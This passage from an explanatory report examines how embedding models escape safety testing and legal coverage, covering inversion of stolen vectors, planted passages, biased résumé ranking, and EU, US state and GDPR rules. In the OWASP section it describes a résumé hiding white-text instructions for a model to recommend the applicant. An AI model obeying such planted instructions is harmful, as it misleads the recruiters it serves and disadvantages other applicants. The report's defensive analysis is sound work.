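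Logs don't cover anyone who has taken the vectors or runs an open retriever on their own collection. Logging who submitted each text and when helps with planted passages, because the operator can remove everything from the same source after finding one bad passage. However, a public web page may have no identifiable author.

Investigating biased ranking requires a different kind of log, because there is no suspicious account to find. If the operator records the scores, cutoff and model version for each search, an auditor can later work out who fell just below the cutoff. Without these records, rejected applicants may be unable to show that the software ranked them at all. Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, because they collect the personal details people type into searches. These judgments are based on how the attacks work, not on measured detection rates.

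### What the documentation measures

Developers of large text-generation models often publish a model card or system card with safety test results, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Those results don't carry over to an embedding model built from the same model. In the 2025 test by BehnamGhader and colleagues, LLM2Vec found the right passage for most harmful requests even though it was built on a safety-trained model.

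The current English version of MTEB, the main public benchmark for embedding models, doesn't measure whether a search returns harmful passages, how much text an attacker can recover, or whether a name changes a ranking. It averages scores on 41 tasks, including retrieval, reranking, clustering, classification and judging whether two sentences mean the same. One task involves toxic comments, but it measures only whether a classifier can recognise them from their embeddings. LLM2Vec-Gen had to use a separate collection to test harmful retrieval.

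A high MTEB score doesn't predict the safety result in either direction, as their figures show:

| Qwen3 model and method | MTEB average | Harmful requests with the right passage in the top five, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights, LLM2Vec | 54.8 | 46.7 |
| 4 billion, LLM2Vec | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| 8 billion, LLM2Vec | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| 1.7 billion, LLM2Vec-Gen | 58.6 | 36.2 |
| 4 billion, LLM2Vec-Gen | 60.6 | 42.5 |
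| 8 billion, LLM2Vec-Gen | 61.9 | 45.0 |

Among models trained with the same method, larger ones retrieved more harmful passages. But the model with the best MTEB average retrieved fewer than the one with the worst, because training method mattered more than general quality. A model card for an embedding model would need to report harmful retrieval separately, along with the results of an inversion attack at a stated text length and a comparison of identical résumés under different names.

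### Which tools transfer to which harms

In the table, "yes" means a tool works as is, "changed" means it works with changes, and "no" means it doesn't work or there is no good evidence that it helps.

| Tool | Stolen vectors | Planted passages | Biased ranking | Harmful search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No: the thief doesn't use the search | No: the query is harmless | No: the query is harmless | Changed: cut harmful text results by 16–23 percent, and picture results by more |
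| Minimum score | No: the thief doesn't use the search | No: planted passages score high | No: the order stays the same | No: harmful matches score high |
| Content classifiers | No: a vector isn't readable text | Changed: one filter caught 80 percent in calibration | No: each résumé is harmless | Yes for queries, 97 percent caught; changed for pages, about half caught |
| Red-teaming | Changed: success is a reconstruction | Changed: success is a rank | Changed: compares copies of a résumé | Changed: success is finding the right passage |
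| Reading written reasoning | No: there is none | No: there is none | No: there is none | No for the retriever; yes for an agent using it |
| Sparse autoencoders | No: explaining a vector doesn't protect it | No: not tested for this | Changed: can show what raised a score, but not tested on applicants | No: not tested for this |
| Linear concept erasure | No: gender still predictable 96 percent of the time in word vectors | No: there is no single trait to erase | Changed: equalises average scores, not shortlists | No: not tested for this |
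| Logs and rate limits | No, unless the thief must query a hosted model | Changed: must record who submitted each text | Changed: must record scores and cutoffs | Yes on a hosted service; no on a private copy |
| Model cards | Changed: MTEB has no inversion test | Changed: MTEB has no poisoning test | Changed: MTEB has no name test | Changed: refusal rates don't carry over |

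## Do laws and standards cover a model that writes no text?

Laws that depend on how people use a system, or on what data it holds, generally cover embedding models, but laws written for powerful AI models mostly don't. A company that uses an embedding model to rank applicants by similarity can therefore have legal duties even when the model's developer has none. An embedding of someone's text will often count as personal data, at least for the organisation that made the embedding.

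### The EU's test for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives special duties to providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition contains no numbers, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model meets it if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

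Many embedding models meet the first condition. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Alibaba reports training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. That gives about 1.3 × 10²³ operations for the smallest Qwen3 embedding model, which has 0.6 billion weights, and about 1.7 × 10²⁴ for the largest, which has 8 billion. Both are above the threshold, the smallest only just. But both models output only vectors, so they fail the second condition. The Commission gives the example of a chess program trained with 10²⁴ operations, which falls outside the test because it generates no language, images or video.

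The test allows exceptions in both directions. A model that fails it still counts as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks well. A regulator could argue that embedding models meet this condition, because the same vectors support search, clustering, classification and duplicate detection. A developer could reply that the model only turns text into a vector, and other software performs the tasks. The Commission's reasoning favours the developer. It chose language generation because models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and considers that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models that do and don't count as general-purpose don't include an embedding model.

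Coverage may also depend on who built the model. The European Commission treats any later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so Gemini Embedding 2 could count as a version of Gemini, and Google's duties for Gemini would extend to it. A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Fine-tuning for embeddings takes far less. Training the largest Qwen3 embedding model on 150 million pairs of 1,000 tokens each would take about 7 × 10²¹ operations, less than half a percent of the original compute.

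The test can also classify two models differently when they do the same job. ULME produces embeddings and also writes answers, so it can generate language. A model that returned the same search results but couldn't write would fail the test.

Applying the Act to these models would do little about the harms described so far. Providers of general-purpose models must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers can be exempt from the documentation. These duties don't include measuring how much text an attacker can recover from a vector, or testing whether a name changes a ranking. Providers must evaluate and reduce wider risks only if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission bases its enforcement on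 its guidelines, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a much higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 60 times the estimated training compute of the largest Qwen3 embedding model. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold.

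California counts the operations used in the original training run as well as in later fine-tuning, so if Google used more than 10²⁶ operations to train Gemini, an embedding model made from it would pass the threshold too. But California's definition also requires that the developer designed the model for "generality of output", and a model that outputs only vectors fits that description poorly.

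Even when California's law covers a model, it focuses on catastrophic risk. It defines this risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example through help with weapons or an AI system evading its developer's control. A stolen vector database or an unfair shortlist would not normally meet that definition.

### Recruitment under the EU's AI Act

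The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on the system's intended purpose, so it doesn't matter whether the model writes text. Annex III lists systems intended for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

Draft examples from the European Commission closely match similarity search. One tool classed as high-risk compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a "top 5" list. Recruiters can override it, but it is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Another high-risk tool searches an agency's CV database and produces a shortlist. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows the results only to that person is not classed as high-risk.

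The hardest case is a database of embedded CVs. The Commission's draft exempts a system that organises information from CVs into an internal database that recruiters can search. Computing and storing the vectors might fit that exemption, but using them to decide which 150 of several thousand applicants a recruiter sees matches the high-risk examples. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, similarly says that pointing a person to relevant data can be exempt, but making a specific recommendation or evaluation is not. It adds that a product with many uses can count as high-risk if its provider doesn't exclude the high-risk uses, which matters to companies selling general search software.

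These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. A system already in service on that date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the embedding model changes every vector and every score, so there is a good argument that it would be a significant change, but the amendment doesn't settle this.

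Once the rules apply, the provider of a ranking system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep logs, allow human oversight and protect the system against attack. The attacks listed in the Act include inputs designed to make a model err and attacks on confidentiality, and these would plausibly cover planted passages and embedding inversion.

The provider may struggle to get the information it needs from the developer of the embedding model. The 2026 regulation requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that a model's supplier will give, but it exempts suppliers of free, open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models". If an open embedding model is not general-purpose, its developer owes the recruitment company nothing under this provision. The Commission's test therefore affects hiring, because a company that builds a ranking system on an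 open Qwen3 embedding model could have all the high-risk duties without any right to Alibaba's help.

The regulation also makes it easier to test for bias by letting providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct discrimination. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. A test with invented names on identical CVs uses synthetic data, so a company may have to try that before it collects data on applicants' ethnicity.

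### Hiring laws in New York City, Colorado and California

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers software that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or ranking, which an employer uses to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The employer must commission an independent bias audit within the year before using the tool, publish a summary and notify candidates. A cosine similarity score is a simplified output. But under the city's rules, it substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

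The audit calculates an impact ratio, which divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group. For a tool that selects people, the rate is the share it selects. For a tool that only scores them, it is

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median / people in the group

Comparing how many people in each group score above the median is a poor way to detect bias in a short list. In the earlier example, the average scores of two groups differed by 0.2 standard deviations. If the groups are equally large, about 54 percent of the first and 46 percent of the second score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio was 0.69 when the cutoff admitted the top tenth of the first group. An audit based on scoring rates could therefore report 0.85 when the ratio for the employer's shortlist was 0.69.

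The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, the basis of the collective claim in *Mobley v. Workday*. The city defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so the audit requirement would not cover a search through old résumés for people to invite. The Commission's draft, however, treats a similar search as high-risk.

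On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act with a narrower law before the act was ever enforced. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, and Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* confirms that these decisions include hiring, promotion and pay. According to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework*, the outputs covered include scores and ranks, so the law could apply to a similarity search.

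The state's attorney general has yet to finish rules that will partly determine how much influence is "material". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) explains that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants the October draft narrowed. Crenshaw also objects that the attorney general has promised only informally to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

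The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended. But on 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline, so employers would be unwise to count on a delay.

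California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day but have a narrower test. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. If a recruiter reads only the shortlist, an applicant whom the search left out has a reasonable argument that the software alone made the decision. The employer could argue that the recruiter made it, but the recruiter chose only among the people on the shortlist.

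### Is an embedding personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition doesn't require the information to be human-readable. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation responsible for the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology.

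An applicant's vector is clearly personal data for an operator that stores it next to the applicant's name or record number. It is less clear whether the vector is still personal data for a company that receives only the vector, such as a cloud host.

The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a similar question in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people about this. A lower court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice set the annulment aside (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

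Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the ruling in three points:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are not always personal data for the recipient.
- The duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data.

Data counts as personal for a recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify the person, as Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that its definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's.

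A host could rely on this ruling if it holds vectors from an unknown model and has no names or text. Long documents are also hard to reconstruct, and most attacks need access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors. But a vector may contain the name itself, whereas the key that linked Deloitte's coded comments to names stayed with the board. Anyone can download many of the models needed to recover a name from a vector, and Vec2text recovered most full names from short hospital notes. For short texts embedded with a known public model, a host would struggle to argue that identification is not reasonably likely.

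In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The opinion concerns trained models, not databases of vectors, but by the same reasoning the success rate of an inversion attack would be relevant evidence. In its draft guidelines on pseudonymisation from January 2025, the board treated coded data as personal for a recipient even when a different organisation held the key, a stricter view than the court later took.

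In November 2025 the European Commission, citing the SRB ruling, proposed adding to the GDPR's definition of personal data that information is not personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. This could have helped hosts that hold only vectors. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the change. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, removed it that month. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The Council must still negotiate with the European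 Parliament, so the existing definition still applies.

California's law is more explicit about formats. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems that can output it. The law doesn't mention embeddings, but its list of examples is not exhaustive, and an embedding from which someone can reconstruct a name looks much like a compressed file. The information must still relate to a particular person or household, or be reasonably linkable to one.

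### Does soft deletion count as erasure?

If an embedding is personal data, Article 17 of the GDPR often lets the person it relates to require the operator to erase it "without undue delay". The regulation doesn't define erasure, and soft deletion leaves the vector on disk, where researchers have recovered it.

An operator could defend soft deletion by arguing that searches no longer use the record. The GDPR lists "erasure or destruction" as separate operations, which suggests that erasure can mean something less than physical destruction. Austria's data protection authority used this reasoning in 2018 to accept that a company could comply by removing the link between the data and the person. Some databases also remove records marked as deleted in a later clean-up, and a short wait before the clean-up might not be an undue delay.

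The argument on the other side is stronger when no clean-up follows. The GDPR counts storage as processing, so an operator that keeps the vector on disk is still processing it. The Austrian decision also gives the operator little support, because it required that nobody could restore the link without disproportionate effort. A soft-deleted vector is unchanged, and reading it takes little more than access to the files. An operator has a reasonable case if it schedules the clean-up promptly and can prove that it ran, but a weak one if it leaves the vectors in place indefinitely.

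California's privacy regulations are more explicit. A business must permanently and completely erase the information from its existing systems, deidentify it, or aggregate it. For archives and backups, the business can wait until it next restores or uses them. Soft deletion on a live server therefore doesn't meet the standard unless the remaining vector no longer identifies anyone.

Destroying an encryption key can count as deletion under SP 800-88, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines for wiping storage media. In the 2014 revision, NIST warned against relying on this method if the device had held sensitive data before encryption began. That warning applies to the epoch key rotation proposed for vector databases, because it encrypts vectors only when a user asks for deletion.

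### Voluntary guidance from OWASP and NIST

The most specific guidance comes from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" (LLM08). This entry covers unauthorised access, leaks between customers who share a database, embedding inversion and poisoned data. OWASP recommends permission checks in the vector store, validation of incoming documents, and detailed logs of retrieval.

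The entry deals with retrieval-augmented generation. In one scenario, a résumé contains hidden white text with an instruction for the text-writing model to recommend the applicant. A recruitment search that only compares vectors has no such model to follow the instruction, but the hidden words would still change the résumé's embedding. The recommended controls would also not address a ranking that disadvantages applicants with certain names.

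NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) covers privacy, security and harmful bias, but it defines generative AI as models that produce synthetic content, which embedding models don't do. The broader *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) applies to systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it covers similarity search. It gives organisations guidance on identifying, measuring and managing risks, but doesn't set a test for inversion or a limit on unequal ranking. NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning is more concrete and describes poisoning, data reconstruction and membership inference.

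All of this guidance from OWASP and NIST is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.
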